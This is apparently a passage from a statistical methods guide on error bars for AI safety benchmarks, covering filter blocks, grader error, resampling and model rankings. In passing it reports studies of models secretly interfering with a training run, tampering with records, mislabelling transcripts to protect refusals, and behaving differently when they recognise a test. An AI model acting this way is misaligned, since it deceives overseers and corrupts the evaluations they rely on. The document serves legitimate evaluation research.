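The standard classification of missing data builds on Donald Rubin's work from 1976. Labels are "missing completely at random" if the chance that a label is missing doesn't depend on the prompt or the response. In that case q differs from r only by chance, and exclusion only reduces precision. Labels are "missing at random", despite the name, if the chance depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as a prompt's area. Exclusion is then biased, but the evaluator can correct the bias by weighting the areas. Labels are "missing not at random" if the chance depends on the missing label itself, even among prompts with the same recorded features. The evaluator can't correct that bias from the observed labels alone.

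Rate limits and server faults are usually close to the first class. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals alongside them, but also gives items that trigger safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. The second description fits blocks better, since a filter is meant to pick out dangerous requests. This is another reason to record blocks separately from technical failures. In *JudgeSense*, a study of language models as graders, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separate responses that the provider flagged as declined from output they couldn't parse.

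Blocks tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of requests. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Gemini to label videos, and its safety layer refused about 1.1% of them. The rate was about 4.8% for nudity and close to zero for gambling, so the audit underestimated some of the categories it was looking for. Blocking can also depend on a request's wording or format. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models harmless logic puzzles, most of them hidden in stories. Anthropic's filters blocked all 120 puzzles that Claude Opus 5 received in formal notation, but only some of those written in prose.

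Concentration alone doesn't show that q is greater than r. A filter may block the most obviously dangerous requests, which the model would have refused anyway, and let through subtler ones on which the model fails. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) provides some evidence of this. It tested seven models on 1,377 ordinary-looking programming requests that had led older models to write code containing links to malicious sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 51% of the requests that named a known scam site and 37% of the others. But the four models with almost no filtering all failed slightly less often on the requests that named a scam site.

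GPT-5's results allow a more direct check of whether the blocked requests were harder. GPT-5 failed on 25.6% of the 637 requests that all seven models completed and, based on the published counts, on 23.7% (140) of the other 590 that it completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter had blocked most of those 590, so the requests it blocked don't seem to have been harder for GPT-5, though they may have been harder for Gemini.

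### A narrow interval around the wrong value

In the constructed case, provider A has 4 failures among 80 answered prompts. A percentile bootstrap on these gives an interval of 1.3% to 10%, which excludes the model's true rate of 14%. Every resample contains only ordinary prompts, so the interval can't reflect how the model behaves on hard ones.

More data makes this worse, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays at 9 points. With ten times as many prompts, provider A's interval would be about 3.5% to 6.5% and provider B's about 11.8% to 16.2%. An evaluator would conclude with great confidence that one model is safer than the other, although they are the same model.

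### GPT-5.6-Sol's 93 blocked requests

Zhu and colleagues found that excluding GPT-5.6-Sol's 93 blocked requests raises its failure rate from 21.5% to 26.6%. The model-level rate is 26.6% if q equals r, but it could be higher, so these two figures should not be treated as the ends of its range.

The table gives model-level rates calculated from the published counts for other values of q. Zhu and colleagues do not report these rates.

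| Assumed failure rate on blocked requests (q) | Model-level rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21.5% |
| 26.6% (same as answered requests) | 26.6% |
| 50% | 31.1% |
| 78.5% | 36.7% |
| 100% | 40.8% |

The first and last rows are worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. Labelling every blocked request safe gives 103/480, and labelling every one unsafe gives (103 + 93)/480. These bounds hold regardless of why the filter blocked a request, and the distance between them is always b, here 19.4 points.

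Ignoring sampling error, the bounds determine most of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 9.2% is below both bounds, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's 49.2% and Qwen 3.7 Max's 64.0% are above both. Only the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 36.7%, depends on q. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol would have equal rates if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on 73 of the 93 blocked requests, a q of about 78%.

A q that high would be nearly three times the rate on answered requests. The four systems without blocks have 24 failure rates, one for each system in each area, and only one exceeds 78%. The model behind GPT-5.6-Sol therefore probably has a lower failure rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on these prompts, but the counts don't prove it, because the filter may have blocked the worst cases. Zhu and colleagues recorded whether each request was blocked, so they could check how often the other four systems failed on those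 93 prompts.

The bounds are much less useful for rare failures. At BioDisclose's strictest threshold, GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate is 0.8% with blocks counted as safe and 1.0% with blocks excluded. Excluding blocks barely changes the score, but the model-level rate could be anywhere between the bounds of 0.8% and 20.2%.

The usefulness of bounds depends mainly on the share of requests that are blocked. In the TikTok audit, labelling all blocked or unreadable items one way or the other moved the main rates by at most 1 to 3 points and left the order of the countries unchanged. In *Scam2Prompt*, the filter blocked 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's requests. If its few other incomplete responses count as harmless, the bounds are 12.9% and 53.1%, which contain GPT-5's entire range of 22.0% to 23.7%. On EnigmaForge, filters blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and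 1.00 on each of the 14 puzzles it answered, but only 0.023 over all the puzzles, which Eisner reports as a lower bound. The upper bound is almost 1, the highest possible score.

### Resampling with the blocks left in

Blocked prompts complicate the cluster bootstrap because the number of answered prompts varies between scenarios. The evaluator should keep each blocked prompt in its scenario and, in every resample, count the failures F, the blocked prompts B and all prompts N. The system-level rate is F/N, the rate among answered prompts is F/(N − B), and the upper bound on the model-level rate is (F + B)/N.

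The denominator N − B has to be recomputed for each resample. Suppose 12 scenarios have 20 answered prompts and 4 failures each, while the other 12 have 10 answered prompts and 2 failures each. The failure rate among answered prompts is 20% in every scenario, so every resample should give 20%. If the evaluator instead divides each resample's failures by the original 360 answered prompts, the interval runs from 17.2% to 22.8% solely because the denominator is wrong.

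Deleting blocked requests before resampling can also remove a whole scenario. If the filter blocked all 20 prompts in one scenario, the evaluator would draw 23 scenarios from the remaining 23, and the interval would describe a benchmark without that scenario.

The bounds themselves are estimates, so they need error bars too. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish between an interval that covers the whole range between the true bounds with 95% probability and one that covers the true value with 95% probability. The second is narrower. If L and U are the estimated bounds, it runs from L − C × SE(L) to U + C × SE(U), where C solves

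Φ(C + (U − L)/max(SE(L), SE(U))) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Φ is again the share of the standard normal curve below a given point. When no requests are blocked, the bounds coincide and C is the usual 1.96. When the bounds are far apart, the true value can be close to only one of them, so the interval can realistically miss on only one side. The whole 5% error allowance can then go to that side, and C falls to 1.645. C is already 1.68 when the bounds are one standard error apart. Using 1.645 every time would be unsafe because coverage can fall towards 90% when very few requests are blocked.

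If all prompts were independent, the standard errors of the two bounds for GPT-5.6-Sol would be 1.9 and 2.2 points. The bounds are more than eight standard errors apart, so C is 1.645 and the interval would be 18.4% to 44.5%. Clustering widens this interval. The published interval implies a standard error of about 4 points for the lower bound. The same calculation for the upper bound would require the number of blocks in each scenario, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. If the upper bound's standard error were also 4 points, the interval would be roughly 15% to 47%.

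The bootstrap works for these bounds because each is a simple average of 0-or-1 labels, but it can fail for more complicated bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* narrows the bounds on HIV prevalence by using information about why data are missing, but warns that the bootstrap may give invalid intervals for the narrower bounds.

### Shared prompts and weighting

An alternative to bounds is to compare models only on the prompts they all answered. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested how well models predict people's emotional reactions to images. Filters removed sexually explicit and extremely violent images for two commercial models, so the paper rescored every model on only the remaining images. Those results therefore don't cover the most extreme images.

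In the constructed case, the shared prompts are the 80 ordinary ones, and both providers' models fail on 5% of them, so they are correctly tied on those prompts. But the result would be the same if provider B's model failed on all 20 hard prompts instead of half, because restricting the test to shared prompts removes the evidence about hard prompts for every model.

*Scam2Prompt* shows how much the restriction can change a real comparison. Over all 1,377 requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate was 12.9% and GPT-5's was 22.0%. On the 637 shared requests, the rates were 22.3% and 25.6%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study concludes that Gemini's filter was the main reason for its lead, which seems right. But it goes too far in calling the two models tied, because the published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.3 to 6.9 points.

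Comparing models only on prompts they both answered can also mislead when the filter screens responses instead of prompts. Suppose two identical models give unsafe responses half the time on each of 100 prompts, independently of each other, and one provider's filter blocks 90% of unsafe responses. That provider returns about 50 safe responses and 5 unsafe ones, a failure rate of 9% among answered prompts. On the same 55 prompts, the unfiltered model fails about 50% of the time, so the identical models appear to differ because the filter removed most of one model's failures.

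Weighting keeps the full set of prompts as the target. The evaluator divides the prompts into groups, computes the failure rate among answered prompts in each group, and averages these rates according to each group's share of all prompts:

weighted rate = Σ (n_g/n) × r_g

Here n_g is the number of prompts in group g, including blocked ones, and r_g is the failure rate among those answered. This gives the model-level rate if, within each group, the model would have failed on blocked prompts at the same rate as on answered ones, which is the "missing at random" assumption.

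For Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Scam2Prompt*, the failure rate among completed requests was 20.8% for those that named a scam site and 22.7% for the others. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the benchmark gives 22.2%, compared with 22.3% without weighting. The weighting makes almost no difference because the two rates are similar. Excluding blocked requests could still cause a larger bias within the groups.

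Weighting fails completely if the filter blocks every prompt in a group. The constructed case has no answered hard prompts to give extra weight to, and Claude Opus 5 has no answered puzzles in formal notation. Software may drop the empty group without warning and still return a number.

The easiest remedy is to report both denominators, as *Scam2Prompt* and Zhu and colleagues do. This doesn't remove the bias, but readers can calculate the bounds from the counts of failures, blocks and total prompts. With the same counts for each scenario, they could also weight the results and calculate clustered intervals. The bounds are the safest choice for comparing models, and evaluators can add a weighted or shared-prompt estimate if they state its assumption.

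### Retrying until a request passes

Retrying each blocked request until it passes leaves no missing labels, but the effect on the failure rate depends on what the filter screens. Take a prompt on which the model fails half the time, and suppose each attempt is independent:

| Filter | One attempt, block counted as safe | Retry until an answer | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks half of all attempts, whatever the response | 25% | 50% | 50% |
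| Blocks 90% of unsafe responses and no safe ones | 5% | 9% | 50% |

Retrying gives the model-level rate with the first filter but 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50) = 9% with the second, because unsafe responses are still much less likely to pass the second filter. In both cases, retrying overstates how often a user who asks once will get an unsafe response. It can also distort a comparison, because the filtered service has several chances to return an unsafe response to a prompt, while an unfiltered service has only one.

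Real filters may not treat each attempt independently. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that Moonshot's filter blocked ten identical requests in a row, although two earlier requests with the same prompt had passed. An evaluator who retried a few times in quick succession could easily have recorded the prompt as permanently blocked. To find which text triggered the filter, the study treated a single block as conclusive but required three consecutive passes before counting text as passed.

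Retrying never gets an answer for prompts that the filter always blocks, so some labels will be missing whatever the retry limit. If the evaluator excludes the prompts with missing labels, the original bias returns for those that the filter blocks most reliably.

*Handling Errors* warns that retries can shift the results if certain kinds of input trigger them more often, and advises evaluators to check whether results differ significantly between retried items and the rest. A difference doesn't prove that retrying biased the results, since the retried prompts may be harder. Recording the outcome of every first attempt is more useful, because the evaluator can then report the failure rate both for single attempts and after retries.

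## Errors that resampling does not show

A bootstrap over prompts reuses the labels that an evaluator already has. It doesn't correct labels, add new prompts, or test a newer version of the model. Errors from the grader, the choice of prompts, or a change of version therefore affect every resample, and the interval doesn't account for them.

### How false alarms swamp rare failures

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its specificity is the share of safe responses that it labels safe, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. If θ is the true failure rate, the measured rate will on average be

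p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a model fails on 1% of 10,000 independent prompts, and the grader flags 90% of unsafe responses and 2% of safe ones. The grader then flags 90 of the 100 unsafe responses and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones. The measured failure rate is 2.9%, with a simple interval of 2.6% to 3.2%, and more than two-thirds of the recorded failures are false alarms. Halving the model's true failure rate would lower the measured rate by only 15%, to 2.4%.

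Real graders can also give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only 25% of its strongest grader's warnings would be correct if 1% of cases contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

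In the example, the corrected rate is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88 = 1%, which is the true rate. But the evaluator has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 2.5% and the evaluator assumed 2%, the corrected rate would be off by more than half a percentage point, when the true rate is only 1%.

### Resampling the human labels too

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation set, a group of responses that both people and the grader have labelled. That set is also a sample, so the interval should allow for its uncertainty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, does this by resampling both sets:

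1. Draw test prompts with replacement and compute the measured failure rate p.
2. Separately, draw validation responses with replacement and recompute sensitivity and specificity.
3. Apply the correction to these three numbers.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

If a benchmark's items are grouped into scenarios, step 1 should draw whole scenarios. Step 2 should do the same if the validation responses are also grouped by scenario.

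A formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity, and a validation set of m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe responses, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

With 500 safe and 100 unsafe validation responses, the standard error in the example is 0.73 points, and the interval is 0% to 2.4%. About 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so testing more prompts would hardly narrow the interval.

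As with other zero counts, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in specificity when the validation set contains no false alarms, because every resample has a specificity of exactly 100%. With 100 safe responses and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that avoids this problem by adding one imaginary correct label and one imaginary error to each group of validation responses.

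### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many grader labels with a few human ones. The evaluator takes the grader's failure rate over all responses, then adds the average difference between human and grader labels on a random sample. A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight λ on the grader's contribution:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all test responses − grader's rate in the sample)

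With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses the human labels alone. PPI++ chooses λ to make the variance small, so a poor grader gets little weight. For the example, with 600 human labels, the approximate standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Grader alone, centred on 2.9% instead of 1% | 0.17 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.73 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.61 |
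| Human labels alone, on a random sample | 0.41 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.31 | 0.35 |

For failures this rare, labeling 600 random responses by hand and ignoring the grader would be better than applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition under which the correction has the lower variance. If the true failure rate is 1% and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 99% for the correction to have the lower variance, even with an unlimited number of graded responses.

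The two approaches also rely on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is biased if the human-labelled set has a different mix of safe and unsafe responses from the test set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a different mix but requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets.

### BioDisclose's grader check

Zhu and colleagues had two people independently label 250 of BioDisclose's 2,400 responses and then settle their disagreements. At the main threshold, the grading program had a precision of 0.854, meaning that people agreed with 85.4% of the failures it recorded. Its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.911. The two people agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.932), so inconsistent human labels probably explain little of the program's error.

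Precision depends on how common failures are, and it will differ between Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.7 Max. Multiplying each system's failure count by 0.854/0.911 would ignore this difference, lowering every score by about 6% and leaving the ranking unchanged.

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the program's specificity, which Zhu and colleagues don't report. Only two sets of counts for 250 responses fit the published precision, recall and four-level accuracy of 91.2%. The program either correctly identified 41 failures, with 7 false alarms and 4 misses, or correctly identified 82, with 14 false alarms and 8 misses. Its specificity in the sample was therefore 96.6% or 91.3%. The correction would change Claude Sonnet 5's measured rate of 9.2% to 6.6% in the first case and 0.5% in the second, and Qwen 3.7 Max's 64.0% to 69.0% and 67.0%, respectively.

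Neither correction is safe to use, because Zhu and colleagues sampled across the program's four predicted levels instead of at random. This helps find errors at every level, but it changes the error rates. The program placed only 123 of the 2,400 responses at L1, for example, and the most consequential errors occurred near the boundary between L1 and L2. If the sample has too many responses near that boundary, its error rates won't match the benchmark's. The sample also pools five systems. The program graded 406 of Claude Sonnet 5's 480 responses as L0, and false alarms are probably rarer among its mostly clear refusals than in the pooled sample.

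Knowing the selection probabilities would largely solve the problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) recommends a random human audit in which the evaluator fixes each response's chance of selection in advance. The evaluator then divides each human correction to a predicted label by that chance, so a correction to a response with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. For BioDisclose, this would require the selection probability of each of the 250 responses, and enough responses from each system for separate estimates.

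### AILuminate's error bands

Version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, accounts for grader error by computing upper and lower limits for a system's score from the grader's false-safe and false-unsafe rates. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe this method and say they consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The limits don't cover the choice of prompts or the randomness of responses, so they are not 95% confidence intervals.

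A band can span several of the benchmark's five grades, and bands are wider for systems with worse scores. The top grade, Excellent, requires unsafe responses on at most 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on the ratio of the system's failure rate to that of a reference system: Very Good up to 0.5, Good between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair from 1.5 to just under 3, and Poor at 3 or above. MLCommons tuned the grader to miss few unsafe responses, so it wrongly flags many safe responses.

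Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias affects grades much less because the reference system's score shares it. That helps, but false alarms added to both rates also pull their ratio towards 1. With the grader from the worked example, a system that truly fails on 3% of prompts and a reference that truly fails on 1% would score 4.6% and 2.9%. The measured ratio would be 1.6 instead of 3, which would change the grade from Poor to Fair. A perfectly safe system would still score 2% because of false alarms and could not earn Excellent.

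### Graders that are less accurate on some models

A grader bias shared by all the models tends to preserve their order, but the order can change when the grader's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of prompts, but the grader's false-alarm rate is 2% on the first and 4% on the second. If the evaluator corrects both scores using 2%, the models appear to fail on 1% and 3.25%. Ameur and colleagues show that a corrected comparison reverses whenever the difference between the two biases is larger than the true difference between the models and has the opposite sign.

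Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The table gives the estimated lead for Gemma:

| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% bootstrap interval |
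|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The first two methods pick the wrong model with high confidence, and the shared correction makes the error worse. PPI++ gets the direction of the difference right, but its interval also misses the true value. Fiedler advises checking the grader's accuracy separately on each model before using a shared correction. The results for mathematics are less extreme, but a shared correction still produces a false difference between two nearly equal models.

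*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the responses. Average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. The graders are probably more accurate on ordinary benchmarks, because people labelled only responses that another automated grader had already marked harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that studies rarely report a grader's accuracy for each model.

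A grader's errors can also depend on how it is told its labels will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" was the correct label. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when told that developers would train models against the behaviour in transcripts labelled "non-compliant", and in 3.3% when told this about transcripts labelled "compliant". The transcripts concerned values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend, so these error rates may not apply to other grading tasks.

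Evaluators sometimes test a ranking by flipping labels at random. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) did this 1,000 times, at observed disagreement rates and some higher ones, and its ranking of models stayed stable. This checks for the effect of random mistakes but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't rule out systematic bias. Changing the grading procedure can matter far more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one method of getting past safeguards had a 96.0% success rate under one procedure and 2.7% under another.

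### Scenarios found by searching

The choice of prompts can bias a comparison even if every label is correct. Lynch and colleagues tested some models more than others while developing their scenarios. They developed the scenario about unauthorized changes to a training run mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did much of the work on the fraud scenario with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

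A simplified case shows why more runs don't help. Suppose two models are equally safe overall, and each one's failure rate varies evenly between 0% and 40% across possible versions of a scenario, independently of the other's. An evaluator tries 20 versions on model A and keeps the one where A fails most often. On average, A's true failure rate in that version will be about 38%, while B's will be 20%. With 20 runs per model, the interval for A extends about 21 points each way. With 2,000 runs, it extends only about 2 points but is still centred on 38%. The extra runs measure the chosen version more precisely but give no information about the versions the evaluator discarded.

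The models used to search for scenarios don't always look worst in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of unauthorized action in the training scenario, but Claude Opus 4.5 tampered with records in only 2 of 20 runs of the fraud scenario. The size and direction of the bias are therefore hard to guess. Evaluators could reduce the bias by searching equally hard against every model and then running all the models on every scenario they find.

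Even without such a search, a score depends on the share of prompts that could plausibly cause a failure. Anthropic calls this share "largely arbitrary" for Petri 2.0 and treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly in relative terms. Doubling a benchmark by adding only harmless scenarios would roughly halve every model's failure rate.

### Models that recognize a test

Capable models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave more cautiously in tests. If a model does this on every prompt, all the labels are too favourable, and resampling them can't reveal this bias.

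To make Petri's simulated conversations more realistic, Anthropic rewrote the scenario instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor model revise implausible messages before sending them. With these changes, Claude models stated less often that they might be in a test. The median reduction was 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the classifier alone, and 21.7% with the rewritten instructions alone.

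Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar after the edits for most of the ten models tested. This is mildly reassuring, but the models still voiced much of their suspicion that they were being tested, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Some models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the edits made opportunities to misbehave less obvious and the models missed them. A change in the failure rate after such edits therefore doesn't isolate the effect of test recognition.

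Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In the training scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The Wilson intervals for these rates, 32% to 81% and 22% to 78%, are far too wide to show whether suspicion made a difference.

### Different versions under one name

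An error bar for a commercial system applies only to the version tested. Zhu and colleagues note that providers may change the underlying model, request routing, hidden instructions or filters without changing the public name. They describe their scores as a timestamped evaluation and log the exact identifiers, dates and settings.

Changing a provider's filter can move a score outside its interval. If OpenAI removed GPT-5.6-Sol's filter without changing the model, the failure rate on the same prompts could be as high as 40.8%, above the clustered interval of 13.8% to 29.6%. A provider could also change a filter while the benchmark is running, and the score would then average over two systems. Sending the prompts in random order would at least keep the change from affecting some scenarios much more than others.

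Rerunning a fixed set of prompts periodically can help detect changes to a model after the original test. A few different labels may only reflect randomness in the responses, so the evaluator needs repeated runs from the original test period for comparison. If the failure rate has clearly changed, the old bootstrap interval still describes the earlier version, but a buyer or regulator who wants to know about the current service needs a new test.

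## Comparing two models and ranking many

Readers mostly use safety scores to compare models. On BioDisclose, Zhu and colleagues report an interval for the difference between GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro of −25.6 to −4.8 points, which excludes zero. The clustered intervals for GPT-5.6-Sol (13.8% to 29.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.8% to 49.0%) overlap, so someone who saw only those on a chart might conclude that the benchmark can't separate the two models.

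### Overlapping intervals

Suppose two independent scores each have a standard error of s. Their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²) = 1.41s, so a difference of 1.96 × 1.41s = 2.77s is significant. A difference between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. If two normal intervals don't overlap, a test of that one pair will always find a significant difference.

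The published intervals for GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini imply standard errors of about 4.0 and 6.2 points. If the two systems had answered different prompts, the standard error of their difference would be √(4.0² + 6.2²) = 7.4 points, and the interval would run from about −29.7 to −0.8, which barely excludes zero. The published interval for the difference is narrower because both systems answered the same prompts.

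### Pairing the scenarios

Some scenarios are hard for most systems. If a benchmark happens to contain many of them, both failure rates go up together and the difference between them changes less. To take advantage of this, the evaluator subtracts one system's failure rate from the other's in each scenario and treats the 24 differences as the data. Their average is the difference in overall failure rates, and its variance is

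Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is large when the two systems tend to fail in the same scenarios. For GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini, the published intervals imply a correlation of about 0.53, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.4 to 5.3 points. For the other neighbouring pairs in the ranking, the implied correlation is 0.25 to 0.36, so pairing reduces the standard error less.

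Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. But Miller understates the benefit in a worked example, where two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24. Miller states that pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a cut of one half.

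The paired bootstrap is the cluster bootstrap applied to both systems at once. In each resample, the evaluator computes both failure rates on the same 24 drawn scenarios and subtracts one from the other. The interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

*Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) uses this procedure with single test examples, scoring every training method it compares on each drawn set. Drawing separate scenarios for each system would discard the pairing and give the wider interval. Readers also lose the pairing when companies test their models on different prompts or publish only total scores.

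### The sign-flip test

Zhu and colleagues also compute a p-value for each pair with a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that neither system is systematically safer, so a difference of +30 points in some scenario could just as easily have been −30. The test flips the sign of each of the 24 differences at random and recomputes their average. The p-value is the share of sign combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. A computer can check all 2²⁴ combinations (about 16.8 million) or take a large random sample.

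For example, if four scenarios have differences of 30, 20, 10 and −10 points, the sum is 50. Of the 16 possible sign combinations, three give a sum of at least 50 and three give −50 or less, so the p-value is 6/16, or 0.375.

The test does not assume that the differences are normally distributed, but it needs enough scenarios to produce a small p-value. With G scenarios, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2ᴳ, which occurs when all the differences have the same sign. With five scenarios this is 0.0625, so even a model that did better in every scenario would not reach the usual 0.05. If Zhu and colleagues had used BioDisclose's six areas as units, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.031.

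The null hypothesis is also slightly stronger than equal average failure rates, because it requires the differences between the two systems to be symmetric around zero. If one system fails badly in a few scenarios and the other fails slightly more often in many, their averages can be equal without this symmetry, and the p-value is then only approximate.

### Ten comparisons at once

A set of m models has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so BioDisclose's five systems form 10 pairs and 12 models form 66. If five equally safe models had independent, equally precise scores, at least one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level about 29% of the time.

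The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. *Alignment Leaderboard*, a public ranking of models on 37 behaviours such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, uses it for its 66 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues use Holm's procedure, which is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. The evaluator multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by 10, the next smallest by 9, and so on down to 1 for the largest. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match.

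The smaller multipliers still keep the probability of making any false claim at or below 5%. Suppose k of the ten pairs are truly equal. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at most 10 − k pairs have come before it, so the multiplier is still at least k. A false claim therefore requires at least one of the k equal pairs to have an unadjusted p-value of at most 0.05/k, which has a probability of at most k × 0.05/k = 5%.

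On BioDisclose, five of the ten pairs have adjusted p-values below 0.001. These are the other five:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | −27.5 | −39.6 to −15.0 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max | −14.8 | −23.3 to −5.4 | 0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol | −12.3 | −21.0 to −2.9 | 0.036 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro | −15.2 | −25.6 to −4.8 | 0.041 |
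| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | −12.5 | −24.0 to −0.4 | 0.056 |

Nine of the ten differences are significant after Holm's procedure, compared with six after a Bonferroni correction. The comparisons are all between deployed services, and blocked requests count as safe.

For Gemini and DeepSeek, the interval excludes zero but the p-value is 0.056, just above the 0.05 threshold. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons did not change this p-value, because the procedure multiplies the largest p-value by one and this is the largest. The correction therefore does not explain the disagreement, even though it was applied to the p-value and not to the interval.

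The interval and the test disagree because they measure the spread of the 24 differences from different points. The bootstrap measures it around the observed average of −12.5, and the sign-flip test measures it around zero. That adds 12.5²/24 to the squared standard error:

6.0² + 12.5²/24 ≈ 6.5².

Under a normal approximation, a standard error of 6.0 gives a p-value of 0.038 and a standard error of 6.5 gives 0.056. The test is more trustworthy here because percentile intervals are slightly too narrow with 24 scenarios. Correcting the interval with the t-distribution widens it to about −25.2 to 0.2, which includes zero and so agrees with the test.

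Gemini is probably safer than DeepSeek on requests like these, but the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from almost zero to about 25 points. The p-value of 0.056 doesn't show that the two are equal, and it is about as strong evidence of a difference as a p-value just below 0.05.

### Intervals for ranks

Pairwise comparisons can be combined into an interval for each model's rank. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) first compute intervals for the pairwise differences that are wide enough to hold all at once with 95% probability. To find the width, they can bootstrap the data, record the largest error among all the differences in each resample, measured in standard errors, and use the 95th percentile of these maxima in place of 1.96. A model's rank then lies between 1 +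 *a* and *m* − *b*, where *m* is the total number of models, *a* is the number that are clearly better than it, and *b* is the number that are clearly worse.

One of their examples ranks five areas of the United States by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton comes third. Linton is clearly above it and Albany clearly below, but the intervals for Trenton's differences from Gordon and Jordan contain zero. Its rank could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 4.

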